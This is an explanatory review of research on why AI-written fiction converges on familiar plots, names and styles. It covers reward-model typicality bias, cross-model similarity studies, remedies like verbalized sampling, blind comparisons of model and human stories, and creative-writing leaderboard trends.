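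The optimisation here works as intended, and the reward model accurately reflects readers' preferences, but a weak penalty turns a slight majority taste into a near-universal habit. With no penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring story for each prompt. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and developers can change the reward along the way. Motwani and colleagues, for example, kept repetition low with a changing rubric.

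### Why raters favour familiar text

The example assumes that readers slightly prefer one ending. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters prefer familiar text in general, a tendency it calls typicality bias. It cites psychological research suggesting that people like what they have encountered before and find easily processed text more convincing.

To model the bias, they add a term to the reward:

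R(y) = (true quality) + α log p₀(y).

The starting model's probability for a text stands in for its familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the earlier formula gives a best policy proportional to

p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

If two plots are equally good, the second factor makes no difference, but the exponent still makes the more common one even more common. If the starting model uses one plot 60% of the time and the other 40%, for example, then with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the exponent is 6. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to 1.5⁶ to 1, or about 11 to 1, so the more common plot appears 92% of the time.

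Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had found equally correct, the more predictable answer tended to receive the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another, each with an error of 0.07. These estimates use the average probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula, which takes the probability of the whole text. Predictable answers may also be clearer or better organised, in which case raters had a good reason to prefer them. HelpSteer also mostly concerns helpfulness rather than fiction, where readers may value surprise more.

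Zhang and colleagues' own measurements of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model suggest that preference data is not the main cause of sameness. The researchers scored the variety of the model's poems from 0% (all identical in meaning) to 100%. More than two-thirds of the drop in variety came before preference training, when fine-tuning on example answers cut the score from the base model's 45.4% to 20.8%. Preference training then roughly halved it to 10.8%.

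Other studies also find that models lose variety at several stages of training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared models' continuations of stories and found that each stage of post-training reduced variation in theme, emotion and style. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the same sequence of training methods reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. Typicality bias is probably one of several causes.

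### Elias and the lighthouse

In 2023, in an early study of sameness, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that 25 templates accounted for about 90% of them.

Current models also repeat the same elements across stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and a character called Elias in 26.5%. The name Elias is about 900 times rarer in contemporary English novels. More than half of the stories from Claude Haiku 4.5 had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

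Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo 3's public training data and found that the 11 words were rare there too. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in post-training contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data, still far below 88.3%. The researchers speculate that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and use what remains.

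Another possibility is that many of the other stories answer detailed requests, such as fan fiction about a particular cartoon, and have little effect on what a model writes when a user asks only for "a story". A few harmless lighthouse stories could then strongly influence the responses to that one kind of request. The bare prompts also make the sameness look as bad as possible, although Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex ones. All four models were small versions, chosen to keep costs down.

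### Different models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could get variety by switching between models, which would work if each model tended to write a different story. The study gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model.

They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 on 79% of the requests. For answers from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for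 word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are too low a baseline for judging similarity, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, about 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

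Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, Schaeffer's team found rivers in 80.5% and many rarer comparisons, including weavers in 13.6%. This correction makes the answers look more concentrated on a single idea. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell how much of the concentration is specific to models. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers from crowd workers but gave up because they suspected that models had written most of them.

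Embeddings also miss much of what people notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their ratings of meaning and at only 0.14 with their ratings of form. A method that matched the answers sentence by sentence did better on meaning, at 0.61.

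Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 recent models on 25 measures and concluded that models say similar things in different words. The average distance between embeddings (1 minus their similarity) was 0.10 for two answers from the same model, 0.18 for two from different models and 0.90 for answers chosen at random across all requests. Changing the model therefore adds some variety in meaning, though far less than changing the request. The openings of two models' answers, however, differed almost as much as those of randomly chosen answers.

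Stories from different models may likewise share a structure while differing in detail. According to 404 Media, researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind studied more than 50,000 model-written short stories and found that they over-explain their themes and favour tidy, single-thread plots. Human stories gave protagonists more morally ambiguous choices and handled time in more complex ways. The stories also differed by model. Events escalated little in Claude's stories, GPT's overused dream sequences, and Gemini's tended to describe characters from the outside.

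### Working with a person or a model

An experiment at Penn State compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of a person and a chatbot, though the comparison is mainly for brainstorming. Partners took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects and writing a creative story. Two of the researchers, Roger Beaty and Clin Lai, described the experiment in *Q&A*, an interview on the university's website (McAuliffe, 2026).

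The pairs with a chatbot produced more uses, about 12 per object compared with 10 for human pairs. Their ideas also looked more original, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The chatbot's suggestions averaged 13 words, compared with three for people's. The human pairs' ideas were more varied, and the difference grew as the pairs kept working together.

The design explains part of this result. The human pairs brought together 136 different people, while all 72 people in the other group worked with a chatbot. But even when the researchers left out the partner's contributions, people produced more varied ideas with a human partner than with the chatbot. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when working with the chatbot.

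### Asking for several answers

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A model tends to give its most typical joke when asked for only one, but when asked for several with probabilities it gives a typical range, which is closer to the variety it learned in pretraining.

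Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems and stories than for jokes. The gains in variety, measured with embeddings, were 1.5 to 2 times as large for bigger models as for smaller ones. The basic method slightly lowered quality, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the drop was smaller for bigger models.

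*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling, which asks a model to give probabilities with its answers, did about as well as asking for many answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers to simple questions, it covered 89.8% of the possible answers with a plain request and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. Such questions are very different from story prompts, but the result suggests that people can get much of the benefit of verbalized sampling just by asking for more than one answer.

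### Removing favourite names

Banning a model's favourite choices can lead it to overuse others. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested eight ways to stop models from reusing names such as Elara and Elias, using 20 models and 44,782 stories. It measured reuse as the probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name. When overused names were banned, models began to overuse different ones, and the share of names used by real people fell by more than half.

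Their own method has the model write a story with blanks for the names and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. A program counts the names used in earlier stories and favours sets that have appeared less often. This reduced the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The proposals alone reduced it by 89%, and adding the running count brought the reduction to 95%. But the method changes only the names, so stories can still repeat other elements, such as a character who keeps a lighthouse.

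### Changing the training

Developers can also build variety into the reward. *PRISM* (2026) lists several recent methods that give extra reward to outputs that are rare or differ in meaning. In the earlier example, an extra 0.1 for sad endings whenever they became the rarer kind would cancel the happy endings' lead and bring the best policy back to an even split. But nonsense is also rare, so a novelty bonus still depends on a judge that can recognise quality. Larson's test of surprise, for example, passed shuffled replies as often as witty ones.

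Some preference methods avoid a separate bonus by training on pairs in which the better text is also the rarer one. The best measured effect that Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite comes from a narrower approach by Paech and colleagues, who trained a model against a list of overused words and phrases. The training suppressed about 90% of them and reduced quality by less than 1%. But like a ban on names, it targets particular expressions rather than plots or ideas.

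Using a base model avoids the loss of variety from post-training. The base version of Tülu 3 had more than four times the variety of the preference-trained version. But a base model may not follow the request, and off-topic text also counts as varied. Verbalized sampling kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety in a model that could still follow instructions, so it is more practical for most users.

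### Can prompting or personalisation solve the problem?

These results support the common objection that research on sameness mostly measures the effect of lazy prompts. If varied ideas are still in the model, users who ask for something unusual should get it, and companies could add such instructions automatically.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, across 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. All five increased variety as measured by embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify.

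The effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about 40% of the reworded answers, twice as many as before, so the true number of ideas could be higher. Nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good. Prompting clearly makes a model less likely to give its most common idea, but the evidence that it brings in new ideas is weak.

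Prompts also have to differ for the writing to vary. If a million people tell a model to avoid clichés, they may all get the same second choice, much as banning the name Elara made another name the most common. Giving the model different personas, as Ajayi and Mitra did with six comic ones, should help more. However, Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work in which detailed personas alone did not make the vocabulary more varied.

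In theory, personalisation would work better across a population. If half of all readers prefer sad endings and a model learns each reader's taste, half of its stories will end sadly. But each reader could still get the same kind of ending every time, because the formula for the best policy now applies to that reader's preferences. A personalised model would also need some reward for variety.

### Whether newer models are more alike

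Patel and colleagues compared answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the task of finding unusual uses for objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Jiang and colleagues' open-ended requests. The direction of change was the same in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, which used different models to represent each company.

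The larger decline may be partly due to format, because Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into one embedding. Two long lists could therefore look alike because they had many uses in common, even if each also contained unusual ideas. Patel and colleagues took only one answer per model for each prompt, and they call the analysis preliminary.

Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026, using at least 30 answers per model for each of 279 requests. They too found that the overall meaning of answers, as measured by embeddings, had become more alike across models. But the distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures, and it grew on 14 of them, including measures of wording and of how answers begin and end. Within a single model, answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

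Both studies cover open-ended requests, and neither reports a separate trend for fiction. The evidence suggests that sameness has grown for someone who uses one model. Switching to another company's model now changes the wording and presentation more than it did in 2024, but probably changes the underlying ideas less.

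## Blind reading experiments: model fiction against human fiction

In most blind comparisons of model and human fiction, people read only one or two texts, without knowing who really wrote them, and rate them or pick the better one. Because they read so few, similarity among a model's stories can't count against it. The results seem to conflict. Readers in one experiment preferred ChatGPT's stories to those of established novelists, while readers in another found them less absorbing than stories by undergraduates. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the readers and in the human writers chosen for comparison.

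### Six stories and 1,682 readers

The best-known recent experiment is *Bot or not*, which Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. News outlets were still covering the study in December, when the American radio programme Marketplace discussed it in *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026).

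In one study, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories. Human authors wrote three and ChatGPT wrote three on similar themes, according to *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Each reader was told, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher, by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). The study's abstract identifies the model only as ChatGPT, which has run on models of very different ability since 2022.

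With about 840 readers on each side, chance differences between readers would typically shift the gap between the two averages by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. Chance differences between stories matter far more, because each side had only three. If some stories are better than others regardless of who wrote them, the typical error in the gap is about 0.8 times the usual spread between stories, and recruiting more readers wouldn't reduce it. Even if ChatGPT's story had won all three pairs, luck alone would produce that result one time in eight. The experiment is convincing evidence that readers preferred these three stories to those three, but weak evidence about model fiction in general.

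Another 905 people each read a story by a person and one by ChatGPT on the same theme, then guessed which was the human one. They were right about 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. If roughly half of them took part in each, random guessing would almost always score between 45% and 55%. The 52% is therefore consistent with guessing, but readers in the experiment with the 39% score tended to mistake ChatGPT's story for the human one. People who reported expertise with AI did better than others, but people who reported expertise in fiction did not.

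### Experiments with other stories

Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) used many more stories and fewer readers in *I, ChatGPT*. They asked 100 German students to each write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a story on each of the same subjects. 380 people each read one of the 200 stories, and the researchers didn't mention AI to them until the end.

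Readers found the students' stories slightly more absorbing than ChatGPT's, rating them 4.90 against 4.65 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person reads a student's story and another reads one of ChatGPT's, the first will be more absorbed about 56% of the time. The two sets did not differ in how enjoyable, novel or thought-provoking readers found them. If the four measures were independent, chance would produce at least one difference this convincing about 16% of the time.

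Appel and colleagues trace the difference in absorption to pronouns. Pronouns such as "I", "you" and "she" made up 11.4% of the students' text and 8.9% of ChatGPT's. First-person pronouns made up 2.8% of the students' words but only 0.2% of ChatGPT's. In a statistical model, the pronoun count accounted for most of the gap in absorption. Adding pronouns to a story might not make it more absorbing, though, since they may only be a sign that the narrator stays close to a character. Testing that would require different versions of the same story. The lack of first-person pronouns would also be easy to correct, because a user can ask for a first-person narrator.

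This result contradicts Sears and Weisberg's less than it seems to, because the gap was small and the model was an early one. Appel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed model-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test on his blog in August 2025. Lawrence and three other established authors each wrote a story of about 350 words, and ChatGPT wrote four. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, 964 people rated them, and three of the four highest-rated stories were ChatGPT's. If all eight stories had been equally good, ChatGPT would have taken at least three of the top four places by chance about a quarter of the time. Lawrence (2025) warned that the test wasn't scientifically rigorous. One author who took the test guessed wrong on four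 of five stories and put two of ChatGPT's at the top. According to Brandywine Books' *Fiction Throwdown*, the human writers did better in a similar contest two years earlier. Both contests used too few stories to measure how much the model had improved.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

All these tests used ordinary chat models. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, also tested models with extra training on good prose. They paid 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Each excerpt had to imitate one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of its style and a detailed outline of the excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

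The team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained each author's copy to reproduce the passages from the descriptions. This training needed only text that somebody had already chosen for its quality, without a judge or a reward. The team left out the passages on which the test excerpts were based.

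The 28 MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one from a model. For each pair, they chose either the better-written excerpt or, with the author's original alongside, the one closer to the author's style. The MFA writers never judged their own work.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, the odds that readers choose the model's excerpt divided by the odds that they choose the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference. Readers had to pick one of the two, so the second odds are the inverse of the first, and the ratio is the square of the first. For example, if readers choose the model's excerpt 58% of the time, the odds are 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, and the odds ratio is 1.38², or about 1.9. The table converts each ratio back into a percentage.

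| Readers and question | Prompting alone: odds ratio | Model chosen | After fine-tuning: odds ratio | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look more extreme than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the first column's results for MFA readers as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but these readers chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the model's. After fine-tuning, their preference reversed much more clearly on style than on quality. On quality, they chose the model's excerpt 58% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%, so they may have preferred it only slightly.

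The fine-tuned models produced only one excerpt for each of the 30 authors, but readers preferred the model's writing to the human imitations for 28 of them. That count depends mainly on general readers, who supplied 21 of every 24 judgements. For the typical author, fine-tuning raised the share of readers who preferred the model's writing on quality by 13 percentage points compared with prompting.

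Fine-tuning on more of an author's text didn't produce a better imitation within the range tested, and neither did spending more, since the cost depended on the amount of text. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but their fee would cover a finished novel, whereas a person would still have to plan, piece together and edit the model's raw text.

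Such a small investment is unlikely to have taught GPT-4o to write from scratch. More probably, the model had already learned a lot about good prose in pretraining, and later training as an assistant gave it a default style that MFA readers disliked. If so, a poor reward may leave much of a model's ability unused, and developers can recover some of it without a better judge. The experiment supports this only for short passages where someone else has decided what happens.

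### Why trained and general readers disagree

Before fine-tuning, general readers slightly preferred the models' prose, but MFA readers strongly disliked it. General readers also agreed with one another far less than MFA readers did, but random disagreement would have pushed their choices towards 50% rather than past it, so they must have liked something that the MFA readers did not.

Clarity is the most likely reason for readers to prefer model stories. Il Foglio reports that these stories are often easier to understand and closer to readers' tastes. It also quotes Cameron Jones, a psychologist not involved in the Villanova study, who thinks models learn to be average, inoffensive and accommodating enough to appeal to almost everyone. Someone who spends a few minutes reading a short text for a survey has little reason to puzzle over it, so a story that states its meaning has an advantage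 over one that leaves it implicit.

In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, readers rated model-written poems more favourably than human ones. Smithsonian Magazine quotes one participant's response to T. S. Eliot: "IT DIDNT MAKE SENSE TO ME OR COME FROM SOMEONE THAT HAS FEELINGS." This reader took the poem's difficulty as a sign that it had no feeling behind it. Others may make the opposite mistake and take plainly stated emotion as a sign of depth.

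General readers are not necessarily wrong, since someone who wants a clear, moving story and gets one has made no mistake. To show that readers confuse clarity with depth, researchers would have to find that readers change their minds after rereading, or that they remember the clearer story less well a month later. None of these experiments followed readers beyond a single session.

The MFA readers may also have recognised the models' style, even without labels, and marked excerpts down for it. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Among prompted pairs, MFA readers were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high detection score. But almost every prompted excerpt had a high score and every human excerpt a low one, so this is mostly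 the same finding as their preference for human writing.

Cliché density accounted for 16% of the link between detection scores and MFA readers' choices. Adding two other stylistic features raised that to 25%, so most of what these readers disliked is still unexplained. After the models were fine-tuned, clichés had almost no effect on the readers' choices.

Training affects what people notice as well as what they like. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave library visitors two GPT-4o stories that he had already used in experiments with translators and translation students. The translators and students had spotted grammatical errors and phrasing that seemed to come from English, but none of the library visitors mentioned either. This may be partly because Farrell had asked the translators and students to look for machine writing, whereas the visitors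 only had to say how much they liked each story.

### Average writers, great writers and longer works

Farrell's experiment compared a story by Alberto Moravia, one of Italy's best-known twentieth-century writers, with two that GPT-4o wrote to imitate its plot and style. Of the 20 volunteers, Farrell kept the 18 who rated all three stories. They gave Moravia's story an average of 6.83 out of 10 and the model's 7.33 and 7.42. Both differences are smaller than the expected error for so few people, so the result is best read as a tie with a slight lean towards the model. This agrees with the larger studies of general readers, even though Moravia was the most distinguished human author in the comparisons.

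Several readers thought the model's stories resembled Cesare Pavese's or Italo Calvino's. Moravia's own story reminded one reader of an English novelist, apparently Nick Hornby. Farrell suggests that the imitations may have seemed more literary, or more stereotypically Italian, than his. But one story from 1954 can't represent great writing in general, and some readers found it slow or wordy.

The human writers in the other experiments ranged from students fulfilling a course requirement to successful novelists. Beating the students is little evidence that a model could write professionally. The MFA writers were far more skilled, and some have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers, but they were imitating other authors for $75 an excerpt. The fine-tuned models were trained on each author's complete works, while the writers' instructions included only 20 samples. Nobody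 asked readers whether a fine-tuned model's excerpt was better written than the original by Han Kang or Rushdie, which would have tested the models against the best human work.

Short texts also remove much of what makes fiction difficult. In the MFA experiment, the instructions included the events of the passage, taken from a published author's book. Neither the human writers nor the models had to invent a plot, prepare for an ending or keep a character consistent over hundreds of pages. A novel of 100,000 words contains more than 220 passages of that length, and every one could be good even if the book as a whole failed. In Gurung and Lapata's early trials, annotators who compared whole chapters always preferred the novelist's, though the model was much smaller than GPT-4o.

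Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short excerpts partly because they thought the models of the time couldn't manage a long narrative without help. They expected later models to overcome this. They also argue that a writer has to sustain the voice and quality of a short passage throughout a longer work. This argument is reasonable for style but weaker for plot, because a surprise in chapter 20 may depend on a dull-looking detail in chapter 2 that a reader of excerpts would mark down.

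Book sales offer some evidence about longer works, although buyers don't choose blind. In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions a separate study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI writing sold less than human-written ones. Readers may have liked these books less, but people who publish with AI may also put out more titles, spend less on editing and covers, or have fewer fans, any of which would reduce sales whatever the quality of the prose.

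### What a label changes

Telling readers that an AI wrote a story lowers their opinion of it, even when a person wrote it. In *Bot or not*, the same stories scored about 3% higher when readers believed that a person had written them. The evidence for this effect is firmer than the comparison between authors, because every story appeared under both labels, so differences in quality between stories cancel out. ChatGPT stories labelled as human-written were rated highest, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

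By these figures, the label affected quality ratings about half as much as the text did. If the two effects add up, ChatGPT's stories would still have been rated about 3% higher than the human ones if every author had been correctly named. The penalty also varied between readers, and people with positive views of AI gave higher ratings to stories with an AI label than sceptics did.

Other experiments found an effect in the same direction. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), readers found stories by ChatGPT nearly as good as human ones but rated any story poorly if they believed an AI had written it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tried several methods and found this penalty hard to reduce, according to the university's *Lit bots beware*. The Princeton study of Raymond Queneau's passages found that language models have the same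 bias, more strongly than people do.

Readers may also penalise stories they suspect a model wrote, even when nobody has mentioned AI. In the experiment by Appel and colleagues, people who suspected this had been less absorbed in their story and thought its author less expert. But they reported their absorption before the question of AI came up, so they may have suspected a model because they found the story dull.

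People may keep reading a story even when they rate it lower. For *Who Wrote It Better?*, Martin Abel and Reed Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Participants read the first half, and some knew that a model had written it. To read the rest, they could give up part of their pay or do a routine transcription task. People said they preferred human writing, but most were willing to spend as much time and money on the story when they knew a model had written it.

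One remedy that Chakrabarty and colleagues discuss is requiring publishers to disclose AI writing so that readers can choose human books. They point out that their blind experiment couldn't test whether disclosure would work, and that readers might still buy the model's book if it were cheaper. Abel and Johnson's result suggests that some would buy it even at the same price. However, their participants had already read half of the story and wanted to know how it ended. Someone choosing between two unread books might pay more attention to the label.

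### When lay readers supply the reward

A reward model learns its labellers' taste, so the general and MFA readers who compared prompted models' excerpts with those of MFA writers would train a model in opposite directions. General readers preferred the models' excerpts in 57% of comparisons, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives the models' usual style a score 0.30 higher than the MFA writers' style. MFA readers preferred the models' excerpts in 27% of comparisons, which gives the models' style a score 1.02 lower.

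Suppose a model initially writes half its stories in each style, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1. By the earlier formula for the best policy, training on general readers' preferences would raise the usual model style to about 95% of the stories, while training on MFA readers' preferences would nearly eliminate it. If the two groups' labels were combined, MFA readers would have to supply about a quarter of them before the data stopped favouring the usual model style.

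Commercial models may already have gone through something similar. Their developers trained them on many people's ratings, and the models write prose that general readers like a little and MFA readers don't. This fits the theory that lay ratings shaped the style, but other parts of training could also have produced it.

General readers don't always prefer the style that trained readers dislike. They chose fine-tuned models over human writers more often than they chose prompted models over human writers. If the Bradley-Terry model holds across the two parts of the experiment, 63% of general readers and 79% of MFA readers would choose a fine-tuned excerpt over a prompted one. This estimate is rough because the two parts covered different sets of authors and no reader compared the two kinds of excerpt directly. But it suggests that both groups would reward the same improvement if the model's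 drafts included writing of that kind. Neither group can reward such writing when every draft is in the usual style, so fine-tuning on good books before reinforcement learning could make lay ratings more useful.

Developers could also pay trained readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $75 for ten judgements of quality, each with a short written explanation. At that rate, it would cost $75,000 to buy 10,000 comparisons, about as many as Jia and colleagues used to train their judge for *Writing-Zero*. A leading laboratory could easily afford that, but its model would then write for graduates of American writing programmes, and most of its customers have different tastes.

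## Trends across model generations and in everyday use

A blind reading experiment tests only the models available when it runs, so showing whether models are getting better requires giving the same kind of test to models from different years. Four public leaderboards do this for writing. People judge the writing on Arena and Hemingway-bench, while language models judge it on EQ-Bench Creative Writing and Lech Mazur's benchmark. The human judges largely agree about which models write best, but the model judges often disagree with them.

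### Votes by ordinary users

The company Arena ranks AI models by public vote. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. In the creative-writing ranking of 22 November 2026, based on 1.5 million votes, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with a rating of 1,525, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521 and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,518 each (Arena, 2026). A model with a four-point lead would be expected to win only 50.6% of contests, so the top models are nearly tied.

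Old models stay on the list, so it also serves as a rough history. The table shows it next to Arena's ranking for all kinds of requests on the same date. Each list has more than 420 models.

| Model | Year | Rank in creative writing | Rank overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 302 | 307 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 2024 | 203 | 236 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 71 | 96 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | August 2025 | 163 | 113 |
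| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | December 2025 | 145 | 108 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 263 | 268 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 95 | 153 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 33 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 2024 | 219 | 265 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 61 | 95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 14 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | 2 | 2 |

Anthropic's and Google's models rose with each of these generations. OpenAI's rose until GPT-4.5 and then fell, much further in creative writing than overall. GPT-5.1 recovered to 83rd place, but GPT-5.2 fell again. If skills from mathematics and code carried over strongly to fiction, as Dario Amodei expects, GPT-5 should have written better than GPT-4.5, but voters thought it wrote worse. This is only weak evidence against Amodei, because OpenAI changed many things between the two models. GPT-4.5 was its largest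 model at the time, and the company may have cared less about prose afterwards.

Ranks exaggerate these differences because many models have similar ratings. The highest-placed model from 2025 is Gemini 3 Pro, at 1,484. Fable 5.2, a year newer, would beat it in about 56% of contests. Progress is also slow in the overall ranking, which includes mathematics and code, where Gemini 3 Pro is only a few dozen points behind the leader. Perhaps the best models now handle most everyday requests about equally well, or perhaps people vote too quickly to notice the remaining differences.

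The same list gives some evidence that larger models within a family usually write better. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, ranks 191st in creative writing with 27 billion parameters, 211th with 12 billion and 282nd with 4 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 ranks 248th with 405 billion, 300th with 70 billion and 353rd with 8 billion. But the smallest of those Gemma models, from 2025, ranks above both the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 2024 and the original GPT-4, so a year or two of better data and training made up for a very large difference in size.

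Arena's method has also changed. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began in May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena now corrects for both biases. It warned that adding older votes of this kind would shift some scores slightly, so a rating from April 2026 may not match one from June.

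Developers can also train models to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear it had customised this version to suit human preferences. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and tightened its rules.

### Judgements by professional writers

The judges for Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* work more slowly. They are screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The launch version drew on more than 5,000 comparisons, and the requests include business and everyday writing as well as fiction. Surge AI sells human-made training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert readers are necessary. But that interest gives it no obvious reason to favour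 one model over another.

By August 2026, the ranking covered 35 models, including several successive releases from the same developers. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the ratings use the usual Elo scale.

| Series | Ratings, oldest to newest | Newest beats oldest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol | 955, 980, 1,038, 1,061 | 65% |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 | 1,015, 1,046, 1,038, 1,038, 1,055 | 56% |
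| Google: Gemini 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash | 1,053, 1,066, 1,075 | 53% |
| Moonshot AI: Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.6, K3 | 885, 993, 1,026, 1,066 | 74% |

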